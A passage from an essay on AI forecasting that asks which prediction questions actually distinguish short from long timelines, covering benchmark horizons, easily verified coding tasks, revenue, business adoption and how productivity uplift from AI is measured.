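The third prediction came true in February 2026, but it hardly distinguishes fast from slow views. The best model already had a horizon of about five hours when Ren and Khoja published the list. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, eight hours was only five months away. The fourth is much more useful because many sceptics would probably give it less than 10%. If a sceptic gave it 5%, a Yes would favour Ren and Khoja's view over the sceptic's by a factor of 13.

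If a list gives only one side's probabilities, readers have to guess what the other side expected. Vague wording can also make an early test inconclusive. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that she decided in the middle of the year that this prediction had clearly failed, but then looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous.

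### Are the questions measuring what is easy to measure?

Sceptics object that all this forecasting effort goes into whatever produces a clear number. Question writers need tasks that a computer can check, and AI is especially good at those tasks because it can also check its own work. It writes a set of tests, tries a solution, sees what fails and tries again, so mistakes that would ruin another project only delay it.

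Greenblatt's experiments support this objection. On two huge programming projects with easily checked results, AI did what would have taken people perhaps three to twelve months, though the code quality was low. On an AI research task that required good ideas, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* adds that such projects are easy to divide among many workers who know little about the whole, and he would expect less impressive results on tasks that are hard to divide this way. AI could therefore reach the maximum score on a benchmark full of easily checked, easily divided work while the research needed for AI 2027's later milestones remained difficult.

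Forecasters now ask about revenue, uplift and adoption as well as benchmarks. Revenue in 2025 was so far above the forecast that Epoch AI suggests AI may be becoming useful faster than people with either short or long timelines predicted. The revenue growth shows that more than test scores are improving, but it doesn't show which group is right about automated research, because it surprised both.

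Questions about AI adoption can address the dispute more directly. Ren and Khoja give a 65% chance that, by the end of 2028, AI will mainly run a business with at least ten employees and $10 million in annual revenue. An owner would have to confirm that AI makes most of the daily decisions. The business must also depend on long-term relations with its partners, which excludes companies that simply sell an app. A sceptic who thinks AI lacks judgement should give this a low probability, even if they expect high benchmark scores.

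Some adoption figures are as misleading as any benchmark. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt points out that Anthropic's employees later reported a speed-up of only 20% to 40%, although AI was probably writing most of the company's code. The share of code written by AI is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much faster the work gets done.

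Uplift is closer to what the two sides disagree about, but estimates of it depend heavily on how the question is worded. Engineers could estimate how much longer their current work would take without AI, and Greenblatt thinks the answer in April 2026 might have been 3 to 20 times. But people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. He prefers to ask how much faster they would have to work without AI to be equally productive, and for engineering he put that at 1.6 times.

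Anthropic reported a fourfold uplift but didn't publish the question it asked, so outsiders can't tell which meaning of uplift it measured. If AI was as useful as making all employees four times as fast, Greenblatt would shorten his median forecast for the automated coder from four years away to 1.3. He expects some people at Anthropic would move their forecasts later if the true figure proved much lower than they believed. He recommends that an outside organization ask employees at several companies the same carefully defined question, especially employees who understand the different meanings of uplift.
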